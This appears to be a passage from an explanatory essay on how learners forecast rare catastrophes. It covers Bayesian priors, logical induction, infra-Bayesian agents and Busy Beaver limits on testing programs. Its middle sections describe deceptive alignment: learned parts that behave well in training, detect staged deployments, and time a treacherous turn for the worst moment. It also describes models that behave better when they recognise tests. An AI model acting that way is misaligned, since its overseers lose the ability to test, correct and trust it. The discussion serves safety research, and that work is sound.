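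Hutter also shows that, for a universal prior, the number of future errors is limited by roughly the amount of information about the true law still missing from the data, plus a small term for the number of observations. In his example, the same million-bit picture appears again and again. The bound on total loss permits about a million errors, but the learner makes only a few more after seeing the first picture. Similarly, someone who has worked out the orbits of the sun and moon from ordinary nights can predict an eclipse without ever having seen one.

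### How safe days confirm "never"

Emmy has seen n safe days in a row and wants the probability of a disaster tomorrow. Laplace answered a similar question by treating every possible daily probability as equally likely beforehand, which gives 1/(n + 2). He believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the probability that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

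Hutter objects that a learner with Laplace's prior can never confirm a universal law. The prior spreads probability over a continuum of rates, leaving none for a rate of exactly zero, and no amount of data can raise a probability from zero. After 1,000 safe days, Laplace's rule gives only a 50 percent chance that the next 1,000 will be safe too. If Emmy instead reserves half her prior for "never" and spreads the other half as Laplace did, the probability of "never" after n safe days is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability of a disaster tomorrow is 1/(n + 2)².

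After 1,000 safe days, Laplace's rule gives a risk of about one in a thousand for tomorrow, and the modified prior gives about one in a million. Both priors seem reasonable and the data are identical, but the forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand, which could easily determine whether Emmy takes a precaution.

The universal prior also confirms the law. Hutter shows that, after n safe days, it gives a disaster a probability of 2<sup>−K(n)</sup>, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. For most n this is at most 1/n. Numbers with a short description are exceptions, so the learner gives disaster a higher probability on day 2<sup>20</sup> than on a random day around that time. Hutter admits this looks odd but doesn't find it absurd, since engineers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. The daily probabilities add up to a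 finite number, so only a limited number of days can have a high probability of disaster.

These results weaken the case for pessimism, because a universal learner becomes confident in real regularities without ever ruling out a computable disaster. The difficulty is the constant factors, which arise because the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Hutter treats an additive constant of 100 as reasonable in his formulas, but in an exponent it becomes a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which could make the learner treat a serious risk as negligible. Hutter proposes giving the learner all existing scientific knowledge first, so that the choice of machine matters less. That should help with disasters that existing science has some bearing on.

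No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, and a computable approximation does not converge to the truth on every computable sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that approximation therefore defeats the purpose of a universal prior.

### Without a true hypothesis

The bound on relative loss holds without realizability, but many stronger results depend on it. For example, Emmy's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true environment is among her hypotheses.

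An agent smaller than its world cannot count on having a hypothesis that describes the world exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any set of hypotheses containing such a description would be far too large for the agent to handle, because the physical world involves far more computation than the agent can perform. The presence of other agents can also make an agent's assumptions false. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may itself fall outside it. If Bob uses a strategy that does, Alice's assumption about him is false.

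A true description of the world might still be short enough for Emmy to store. Demski and Garrabrant allow that she could know the correct laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. But if she can't work out what they imply for tomorrow, she can't check this hypothesis against what she sees, so she can't use Bayes' rule to update its probability.

Without realizability, a learner's posterior can oscillate forever, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated. It can also estimate averages and hidden variables poorly and get causes wrong. All of these failures can affect forecasts of rare events.

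Oscillation is the least obvious. Suppose rain falls on half of all days, independently, but Emmy has only two hypotheses. Under the first, 40 percent of days are wet and the dyke fails on one day in 10 million. Under the second, 60 percent are wet and it fails on one day in 100,000. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 1.5, and each dry day divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 days, 100 more wet days than dry ones would be an ordinary fluctuation, yet it would give odds of about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. If dry days later led by 100, she would favour the first hypothesis just as strongly. Her estimate of the risk to the dyke would keep jumping by a factor of 100 because of chance variations in the rain, which are not evidence about the dyke. Her total loss would stay within its bound throughout.

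Calibration means that events Emmy gives a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. Her neighbours can check this for her rain forecasts within a few months. By the rule of three, confirming that the dyke fails at most once in 100,000 days would take 300,000 days without a failure, which is more than 800 years.

Missing hypotheses can also distort estimates of averages. If the 20-metre flood that comes in one year out of 10,000 costs €1 billion, it adds €100,000 to the average yearly damage. If all of Emmy's hypotheses cap floods at 5 metres, she estimates that contribution as zero. Relative bounded loss doesn't help, since it compares her only with experts who make the same mistake.

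Ice is the hidden variable for the delivery robot that is dangerous only on icy days. A learner whose hypotheses leave out ice can at best spread the risk evenly over the year, which makes it too cautious in July and not cautious enough in January. Mistakes about causes do harm when the learner acts on them. Suppose a town reinforces its dyke whenever the river is high. Reinforcement then often precedes floods, and the hypothesis that reinforcement causes floods may fit the records well. Acting on that hypothesis, Emmy would stop the reinforcement. Demski and Garrabrant note that even for AIXI, the known results about the quality of its actions assume realizability.

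These failures are possible but not inevitable. No weather model describes the atmosphere exactly, yet several AI models forecast record heat well. An approximate hypothesis can be good enough if the data test the part of it that matters, but for a rare catastrophe the data may not test that part.

### Logical induction

Emmy's trouble with the correct laws of physics is a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Ordinary Bayesian theory assumes that the learner knows all these consequences. According to Demski and Garrabrant, if a learner that doesn't know them simply updates a computable prior on each theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing wildly.

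*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solves this particular problem by treating beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the learner's probability for the statement. The traders are programs that compute their trades efficiently. A learner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this criterion.

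This has many useful consequences. For example, the price of each statement must settle down, because if it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that the program prints one of these numbers on input n. These probabilities approach 1, even if running the program on each input takes far longer than n days.

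The guarantee is that, for any margin of error, there is some day N after which all of these probabilities are within that margin. The definition sets no limit on N. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the properties they prove hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on the speed of convergence.

Now suppose that the program prints 3 on input 1,000,000 and nowhere else, and that this output opens a floodgate. The guarantee still applies to all the other inputs, but it doesn't limit the learner's error on this one. For a limited time, a trader who foresaw the exception could sell a share for almost $1 and never have to pay out. The criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so it allows any finite number of absurd prices, including one for a single catastrophe.

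The results on calibration are also about the long run. If the learner assigns a probability of about 80 percent to infinitely many statements, and the share of them that turn out true converges, it converges to about 80 percent. The share need not converge if the outcomes come in clusters. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100 and more statements, where every statement in a cluster depends on the same unpredictable digit of π. Fifty percent is the right probability for each statement, but a learner that assigns it will look very badly calibrated after one enormous cluster has come out true. An observer with a finite record could not tell this learner from a bad one.

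### Preparing for the worst in a set

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, a hypothesis can specify a set of probability distributions and leave open which one applies, so it doesn't have to give every observation an exact probability. The agent chooses the action whose worst-case expected reward across these distributions is highest.

Such a hypothesis can be true without being complete. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that may be able to predict a falling cup with ordinary probabilities, but can only set limits on how the people in the house will behave. If their behaviour stays within those limits, the hypothesis is true, even though the robot has no exact model of anyone. This makes realizability a much weaker assumption.

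For Emmy, it would mean putting "never" and "on day 1,000" in one set without giving them weights. If a precaution costs €1,000 and prevents a loss of €10 million, she takes it on day 1,000, however unlikely she had thought the catastrophe was. But if she doesn't know the date, she has to include every day in the set and pay €1,000 each morning. By day 1,000 she has spent €1 million, and if the catastrophe never comes, she keeps paying forever.

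In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment, it repeatedly chose between two levers. One gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 70 percent and the other with a probability of 30 percent, but the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the 70 percent lever also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The agent considered both worlds possible without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability. Regret here is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

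| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule protected the agent against a badly wrong prior, but an agent using it did no better than a Bayesian agent with a correct prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse lever in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. Because the agent avoided the better lever, it never gathered evidence that the lever was safe. Even if each catastrophe adds 1,000 to the Bayesian agent's regret, a catastrophe rate of 1.5 percent adds only about 15 per run, which is less than the other agent's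 regret from its caution.

The agent also started with the trap among its hypotheses, and the method offers no protection against a disaster that every hypothesis leaves out. Adding hypotheses helps only up to a point. If the set includes a disaster for every possible action, including each precaution, the worst cases may all be equally bad, in which case the rule no longer favours any action. Aryal and colleagues tested only problems with few outcomes and few hypotheses, in which the agent's choices do not change the situation it faces next.

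The theory has advanced further than the experiments. It measures regret against the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy proved that, for a class of repeated choices called robust linear bandits, total regret over T rounds can be kept proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Their method was not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented an efficient algorithm with the same growth rate for a special case in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, is one such change. The problem is then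 hard even if the learner already knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the best action.

This efficient learner takes every possible outcome into account but gives less weight to those it has seen no sign of. It keeps a guess about the average outcomes each action can have. To score an action, it adds an amount to each outcome's reward, which is larger the worse the outcome fits the guess, and takes the lowest sum. A terrible outcome that fits the guess badly may therefore not lower the score at all. The learner repeats the action with the highest score and widens the guess once the average outcome it observes is too far from it. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the number of such surprises grows only with the logarithm of T. But the regret bound also grows with the range of possible rewards, so allowing for a very bad outcome weakens it. They accept that the learner may never find out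 about outcomes that never occur, which is reasonable when the aim is low total regret. If a harmful outcome first occurs on day 1,000, though, the learner may have made no allowance for it until then.

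## Learned parts that may fail when the stakes are highest

In the examples so far, the learner could not control when the catastrophe came. Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned about a learned part of Emmy that can choose when to cause one. They argue that trial and error, an ordinary way of solving problems, can produce a part whose perfect record gives Emmy little reason to trust it.

### How a search can find another searcher

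Suppose Emmy has to operate a town's floodgate and doesn't know how. She can split the job into smaller ones, such as measuring the river and moving the gate, but at some point she won't know how to split it further. She then has to try many control routines and keep the one that works best. Engineers who train a translation system do much the same, because finding a good system this way is easier than writing one by hand.

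If the range of possible routines is wide enough, the winning routine may itself work by searching. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. A training process is an optimizer because it searches for settings of a network's internal numbers that reduce the loss. If the resulting network also searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that found it is the base optimizer. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, which for Emmy is the learned part,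 and not to a smaller agent inside it.

A mesa-optimizer gets its goal from training rather than from a programmer. Training keeps whatever performs well on the cases it checks, so the goal only has to produce good results on those cases. Demski and Garrabrant expect it to differ from the intended goal, because a mesa-optimizer that only repeated the search that found it would be useless. It has to pursue a simpler goal that usually serves the intended one. For example, if the base optimizer's goal is to make pizza, the mesa-optimizer's goal may be to knead dough.

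Hubinger and colleagues describe a program trained to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the program earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. If it has learned the second goal and is later put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

Emmy's floodgate routine could go wrong in the same way. Perhaps it has learned to keep the reading on the river gauge below 5 metres. This protects the town as long as the gauge works. If the gauge jams at 3 metres during a storm, the routine won't respond to the rising river.

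### Behaving well until training ends

A jammed gauge is bad luck, but the routine becomes much more dangerous if it also understands that Emmy is training it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a program that runs for five episodes, the first two of them in training. The engineers want it to go to A, but its own goal is to reach B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes it so that it always goes to A afterwards, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, training doesn't change it and it can go to B in the other three, so it starts by going to A.

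Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The part's goal must extend beyond the next round of training, or the part would have no reason to give up B today. The part must represent, at least roughly, that training selects it for a particular goal and what that goal is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, though this expectation can be wrong.

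The part could pick up the necessary knowledge from the data it needs for its work. For example, a program that forecasts technology share prices might receive information about current AI methods and infer how engineers train programs like itself. Restricting such information may help, but many useful systems will need it.

Training also stops adjusting a part's goal once the part cooperates completely, because training adjusts only what affects the results and the goal no longer does. If the part acts on its goal too early and training corrects it, the correction may leave the goal unchanged and instead improve the part's planning until it makes no more detectable mistakes.

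In Emmy's records, all of this looks like success. But the rule of three applies only if the test resembles later use, and here it does not. For a part that behaves well because it is in training, a clean record limits only the failure rate in training. (Demski and Garrabrant argue that observation is a weak basis for trust even with a program that only has to print 1 forever.)

The low error rate is also not reassuring because a treacherous turn is an error whose timing the part can choose. Suppose that opening the gate by mistake costs €1,000 on 999 days out of 1,000, and €10 million on the remaining day, when the river is at its peak. If the part makes exactly one mistake in those 1,000 days, the expected cost is about €11,000 when the day is random, and about 900 times as much when the part chooses the worst day.

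Backups may not help, because identical copies of a part would have the same reasons to act at the same time. Hubinger and colleagues describe Christiano's scenario, in which people can recover if one automated system turns on them but not if many do at once. He thinks a simultaneous failure like this may be most likely to happen first during a war or a natural disaster.

### Rehearsing deployment

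Emmy could try to catch such a part by staging false deployments, in which she pretends that training is over, watches what the part does, and corrects it if it misbehaves. After many of these, she might hope that the part will treat the real deployment as another test. Demski and Garrabrant compare this arrangement to nested dreams.

They expect this kind of learning to converge poorly, since learning normally aims at good average performance. A part that behaves well in 1,000 rehearsals and causes a disaster in the real deployment has still behaved well in 99.9 percent of cases. If the part detects a rehearsal and behaves well, training has no error to correct. Only rehearsals it mistakes for the real deployment lead to corrections, and these may just make it better at detecting rehearsals.

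The part may also have good reason to wait. Suppose the real deployment in the example with A and B now lasts 1,000 episodes, and the program expects an unmistakable sign of it while 200 episodes remain. If the program waits for that sign when training appears to end, it can go to B 200 times. If it acts at once, it gets 1,000 visits to B if the end is real but only one if Emmy has staged it. Acting at once is better only if the program thinks there is more than about a 20 percent chance that the end is real, and every rehearsal it remembers is a reason to lower that estimate.

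If the program expects no such sign, it gains nothing by waiting and will probably reveal itself in a rehearsal. So rehearsals can work, but only if the program cannot count on better evidence later. This is hard for an embedded agent to ensure. Emmy is smaller than the world, so her staged deployments leave things out, and she may not be able to fake a month of realistic weather readings from every station upstream. Demski and Garrabrant advise against designs in which an agent has to outsmart its own parts, unless there is a strong explanation of why it always can.

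Another option is to tell the part which moments matter most so that it takes special care, much as an engineer can give rare accidents extra weight in training. But a part with its own goal could use this information to plan its attack. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy has to hope the part cannot work out which moments are critical. She can check it only on less important cases, and has to assume that it will behave the same way on the important ones. If it can tell them apart, its behaviour in the cases she checks is poor evidence of how it will behave in the important ones.

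*Giving AIs safe motivations* describes a closely related difficulty, "generalization without room for mistakes", as the most fundamental problem in controlling what AI systems are motivated to do. A system has to reject catastrophically dangerous options even though nobody can safely offer it those options as a test.

### Benign and malign failures

Whether Emmy should tell a part when the stakes are high depends on what kind of failure she fears. If her floodgate routine only makes honest mistakes, it would help to tell it that tonight is critical, since it could check its readings twice. But if the routine is working against her, the same warning would help it fail deliberately when that would do the most harm.

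Christiano drew a similar distinction in 2018 between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it can't handle an unfamiliar situation. The weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone failed in this way. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. This doesn't require deception. The program that heads for red objects in a maze with blue doors is failing malignly, even if it has no model of its own training.

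Benign failures can also be disastrous. People in the town may drown whether a routine freezes in an unfamiliar storm or opens the gate on purpose. Christiano compares benign failures to security holes, which an attacker can exploit but which do not by themselves work against people's interests. He doubts that anyone can or needs to eliminate benign failures in every possible case. He focuses on malign failures because they consistently favour the system's goals over people's, and because he thinks they are less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

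The boundary isn't always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is ordinary incompetence. But the search may find a strategy that scores well only because of that error, and the system will then carry it out skillfully. Christiano hopes to sharpen the boundary by building systems that accept correction instead of pursuing their best guess at what people want, although he calls this hope highly speculative.

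### Machinery that training must have exercised

Christiano also argues that looking inside a network should work better against malign failures than against benign ones. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each of the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It cannot make a part of the network good at anything if that part never affects the results in training. A malign failure requires competence, so it must use machinery that was already active in training but serves a harmful purpose under new conditions.

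A floodgate routine that has the goal of flooding the town must be able to predict the river, work out what moving the gate will do, and compare plans. It uses all these abilities on ordinary days to keep the town dry. If it will act only after training ends, it also has to check whether training has ended, and it has to run that check on ordinary days too, when the result is "not yet". A benign failure need not leave any such trace. For example, if the routine has never encountered ice, nothing it does in July will show how it handles a frozen gate.

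This would make the inspectors' job much easier, because they could watch the network at work on its actual training data and look for signs that its good behaviour depends on some condition, rather than having to imagine every situation it might face. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems, and the humans solve the problems in every test. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

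Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, had doubts about this. He thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems do not generalize well beyond their training data. Shah was somewhat sympathetic to that assumption but not confident in it, especially for systems with general intelligence. If a system can act intelligently in situations unlike any in its training, watching it on the training data could miss the behaviour that matters.

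Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. In his view, a system may well act intelligently in a new situation, but the machinery it uses there must have done something in training, because performing well in training is the only thing that made it intelligent. Shah accepted the clarification and blamed the misunderstanding on an ambiguous phrase in the original argument. Shah had also separately objected that inspection adds safety but probably cannot guarantee that people will see every possible failure in a form they understand.

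Even when clarified, the argument is more convincing about the machinery than about what triggers a failure. A capable planner could work out for the first time during deployment that flooding the town would serve its goal. All of its machinery would have been active in training, but it would never have checked whether training was over. The inspectors would then have to recognise the goal itself as dangerous, for example by noticing that the routine plans around the gauge rather than the river. The argument also offers no protection against sabotage, since a part written by hand can be competent without training. Christiano himself warns that the reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong.

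In an earlier exchange, another researcher asked Christiano about a system that spends 99 percent of its thinking on its task and a well-hidden 1 percent looking for signs that it has left training. The researcher believed that only a complete understanding of the system's thinking would reveal the 1 percent. Christiano disagreed. He argued that gradient descent keeps only what helps in training, so the hidden reasoning would have to be tied to machinery that produces good results, and inspectors could look for it there. But he agreed that inspection fails if it cannot detect the system checking whether it is in training.

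If inspectors find something suspicious, they shouldn't just train the network until the signs disappear. Doing this repeatedly could leave only the failures they don't understand. Christiano recommends that developers treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they have great faith in their methods.

### Does training produce such parts?

The argument for treacherous turns assumes that training produces optimizers with long-term goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues note that some trained systems, such as image classifiers, are generally not optimizers. They also cite experiments in which networks learned optimization algorithms, so training can in principle produce optimizers. They call their analysis of when training leads to deception speculative. Demski and Garrabrant cite this work, but Garrabrant is an author of both papers, so neither is independent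 support for the other.

Both papers use evolution as an example. Evolution selects organisms for reproductive success, yet it produced humans, who pursue their own goals and sometimes decide not to have children. Some humans also understand evolution and interfere with it. The example shows that a search process can produce a searcher with different goals, but it gives little evidence of how often training does so. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

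It is also unclear whether training would favour a deceptive part over an honest one. Deception takes extra computation, because the part has to look out for opportunities as well as do its job. Training that penalizes slow programs would therefore favour honesty, though on a difficult task the extra computation might be negligible. Training that favours compact programs could instead favour deception, because a deceptive part can look up some of the intended goal in its surroundings, while an honest one has to store all of it.

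*Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by the sceptic Wheaton, lists four properties that a model would need to become deceptively aligned: goals about the outside world, concern for the long term, an understanding of the intended goal, and an awareness that it is in training and that its actions affect how training changes it. The order in which these develop could matter a great deal. If a model understands the intended goal before it has any long-term goal, training may give it the intended one. If it develops a different long-term goal first, it can use its understanding of the intended goal to hide its own. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a model may learn what is rewarded in training faster than training can change its goal, which would favour deception.

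Shah is also fairly optimistic. He told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He thinks the ordinary alignment methods AI companies already use will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment.

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that advanced language models can often recognise a test, and that some behave better when they do. This makes test results less reliable. The models may simply have learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests, so the research does not show that they have hidden long-term goals.

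In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano is optimistic about using inspection and other methods to make sure that a learned part has the intended goal, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, is pessimistic. Seeing whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight could change Christiano's mind.

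Such observations may be more informative early on. Good behaviour in tests does little to show that a very capable system is honest, because a skilled deceiver would behave the same way. But a system that is only beginning to deceive should sometimes misjudge the moment and act while its engineers can still correct it. If engineers look hard for such attempts in weaker systems and find none, that is some evidence against this account. The evidence is weaker if training has already removed the attempts that were easiest to catch.

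## How long a program must be watched before it can be trusted

Demski and Garrabrant replace the floodgate with a much simpler problem to find out what Emmy could learn from observation alone. She needs a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Demski and Garrabrant say this would be easy if she could examine the code, but the products of machine learning are often hard to analyse. They therefore assume that she can't understand the code at all and can only watch what it prints.

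Let W<sub>p</sub> be the time at which program p prints its first 0, assuming one digit per step. If p never prints a 0, W<sub>p</sub> is infinite and the program is trustworthy. There are at most 2<sup>L</sup> programs of length L bits, so among those that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest. Demski and Garrabrant call that time BB(L), because it is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

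After BB(L) steps without a 0, Emmy can be certain that her program is safe, since every unsafe program of that length would have printed a 0 by then. She can't be certain any earlier, because at least one program of the same length has printed only 1s so far and will still print a 0. She has to wait this long even if the program she picked simply prints 1 forever.

### Why no formula gives the waiting time

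BB(L) is a definite number for every L, but there is no general method for calculating it, or even a larger number that Emmy could safely use instead, because BB(L) eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate.

This is because for any such function f, however fast it grows, a program can calculate f(L), print that many 1s and then print a 0. The instructions take a fixed number of bits, and writing down L takes only about log<sub>2</sub> L more, which is 20 bits when L is a million. Once L is large enough, the program fits into fewer than L bits, and padding brings it to exactly L. A program of length L can therefore print f(L) 1s before its first 0, so BB(L) is larger than f(L). If Emmy's rule is to watch for 2<sup>L</sup> steps, or for 2 to the power of 2<sup>L</sup>, some sufficiently long program will print its first 0 only after Emmy stops watching.

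Demski and Garrabrant also consider the average over programs of length L, in case the slowest program is unrepresentative. This average also outgrows every computable function. The slowest program alone contributes BB(L)/2<sup>L</sup> to it (they write BB(L)/exp(L)), even if every other program adds nothing. If some computable function g(L) were always at least as large as the average, then 2<sup>L</sup> × g(L) would be computable and at least as large as BB(L), which is impossible.

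Emmy could also insist on programs that work quickly, since a part that is working against her needs time to compute. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a program that waits a long time needs only slightly more code to wait even longer. Limiting the work done per digit wouldn't prevent this, because a program can run a huge calculation one step at a time, printing a 1 after each step and a 0 when the calculation ends.

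A limit on memory helps in principle. If everything that changes while the program runs fits into m bits, the program has only 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. After 2<sup>m</sup> steps it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Every real computer has limited memory, so we can compute the longest we might have to watch a program running on it. But with just 64 bits of memory and a billion steps a second, that could be 585 years, and each additional bit doubles it.

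Emmy may not need a guarantee for all time. If she plans to use the program for a million steps, she can first run a copy for a million steps and see exactly what it will do. This works because the program takes no input. A floodgate routine responds to the river, so testing a copy this way would require next year's river readings.

### From five states to six

Radó defined his function for Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape. At each step, the machine reads a 0 or 1 from the tape and looks up that symbol and its current state, one of n, in a table. The entry specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. If the entry is blank, the machine halts. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, if it starts on a tape full of 0s. Halting here corresponds to printing a 0 in Emmy's problem.

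Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the known values:

| States | Possible machines | Longest run before halting | Longest run divided by number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 21 | 0.000004 |
| 4 | 7.0 billion | 107 | 0.00000002 |
| 5 | 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 | 0.000003 |
| 6 | 60,000 trillion | more than 2↑↑↑5 | too large to write out |

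Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered the five-state record holder in 1989. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state one. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved it in 2024, using software that checks every step.

Up to five states, the machine that is slowest to halt hardly affects the average. With five states, it adds about three millionths of a step to the average over all 16.7 trillion machines. Many of those machines are duplicates or differ only in table entries that are never used. Leaving them out reduces the number that halt to about 48 million, and even among these the slowest adds only about one step to the average.

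One more state changes this completely. According to *BB(6)*, the bbchallenge collaboration's page on the six-state problem, the record was 436 steps in 1964 and had grown to a number with 36,535 digits by 2010. A contributor known as mxdys broke the record in June 2025 and again nine days later, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. The new record is above 2↑↑↑5. If H is the value of a tower of exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) with 65,536 twos, then 2↑↑↑5 is a tower with H twos. Dividing it by 60,000 trillion makes no noticeable difference.

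### The average machine and the typical one

When a single machine determines the average, the average says little about the rest. Of the 48 million distinct five-state machines that halt, 99.97 percent do so within about 130 steps, and only 183 run for more than 4,100. Another 133 million never halt. From these counts one can work out how much trust a machine earns by running for a while, if Emmy has drawn it at random from the distinct machines:

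| Steps without halting | Chance that the machine will still halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 130 | 1 in 10,700 |
| 4,100 | 1 in 727,000 |
| 47,176,870 | 0 |

This is far more reassuring than the rule of three, which after 4,100 safe steps would still allow a failure about every 1,400 steps. The difference comes from knowing how the whole population of machines behaves, which mathematicians know for five-state machines only because they have settled every case.

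Very short programs can behave just as well in other programming languages. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu examined every program of up to 84 bits, or twelve characters, for one machine. They proved that any of these programs still running after 100 instructions would never halt.

### A general result and its assumption

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, tried to establish something similar for programs of any length. They prove that, for any length N and any number k, one can calculate a time T such that an N-bit program still running at T has a probability below 2<sup>−k</sup> of ever halting. For k = 20, that is about one in a million. Emmy could then compute a waiting time after all, if she accepted a small risk.

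But the proof assumes that the possible run times follow some computable probability distribution. Any such distribution gives very late times little probability, so the proof only needs a late enough T. The result therefore comes mostly from the assumption. In one of Calude and Stay's examples, T depends on k and a constant but not on the length of the program, even though longer programs can run much longer before halting.

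Calude and Stay defend the assumption with a second argument. If an N-bit program halts at time t, then the instruction "run this program and count the steps" describes t in only slightly more than N bits. Most large numbers have no description that short. So a program that has run for longer than 2<sup>2N</sup> steps, up to a constant factor, can halt only at exceptional times, which make up a shrinking share of all times.

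That is true, but it doesn't make halting improbable. A program halts at most once, so its halting time is always a vanishing share of all the times it might have halted. A single 0 is still a catastrophe, even at an exceptional time. The threshold is also impractical, at more than 2<sup>200</sup> steps for a 100-bit program. Calude and Stay call such computations hopeless for most interesting mathematical conjectures, whose programs are longer than 100 bits. They also note that the choice of machine can make the threshold artificially small or large.

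Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, count programs without assuming a distribution of run times. They ask how long one must wait until all the halting programs up to a given length, except a given fraction, have halted. The answer again involves the Busy Beaver function. They also stress that any claim about "most programs" depends on the programming language. For example, if a Turing machine's tape has an end on one side, most machines soon fall off it, so it becomes easy to tell whether nearly all machines halt as the number of states grows. They describe the corresponding question as open for the usual tape, which is endless in both directions.

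### Why a learned part is not a random draw

Demski and Garrabrant could answer that statistics about random programs don't apply to a learned part, because training selected it to behave well under observation. This is a good reply, but selection alone doesn't justify it. If Emmy draws five-state machines at random and keeps the first one that runs for 4,100 steps, she has also selected for good behaviour. The chance that it will halt is still only 1 in 727,000, because the table already takes that test into account.

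The five-state machine has no input and runs the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so the time of its failure doesn't depend on when the test ends. The important difference with a learned part is that it receives input, so it may be able to delay a treacherous turn until the test is over.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the parts that pass Emmy's first tests will print 1s only until she stops watching. Watching longer will eliminate parts that fail at arbitrary times, but none of the parts that fail only after she stops. However long she watches, at least 1 in 100 of the remaining parts will fail after she leaves.

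A preference for short programs has a similar weakness. Demski and Garrabrant note that a short piece of code is less likely to contain a hard-coded exception. Specifying step 8,306,417 takes about 23 bits, so a tight limit on length makes such exceptions rare. But a part of a program that can detect the end of a test doesn't need to store the end date, and the same few instructions work however long the test lasts.

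How much Emmy can trust a program with a long clean record therefore depends on how often its training process produces a part that waits for her to leave. Demski and Garrabrant's argument from the Busy Beaver function shows that no computable waiting time would make her certain about programs of every length, but it doesn't establish how common such parts are. If they are extremely rare, a long clean record could justify a great deal of trust, though it would never be proof.

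### What reading the code would change

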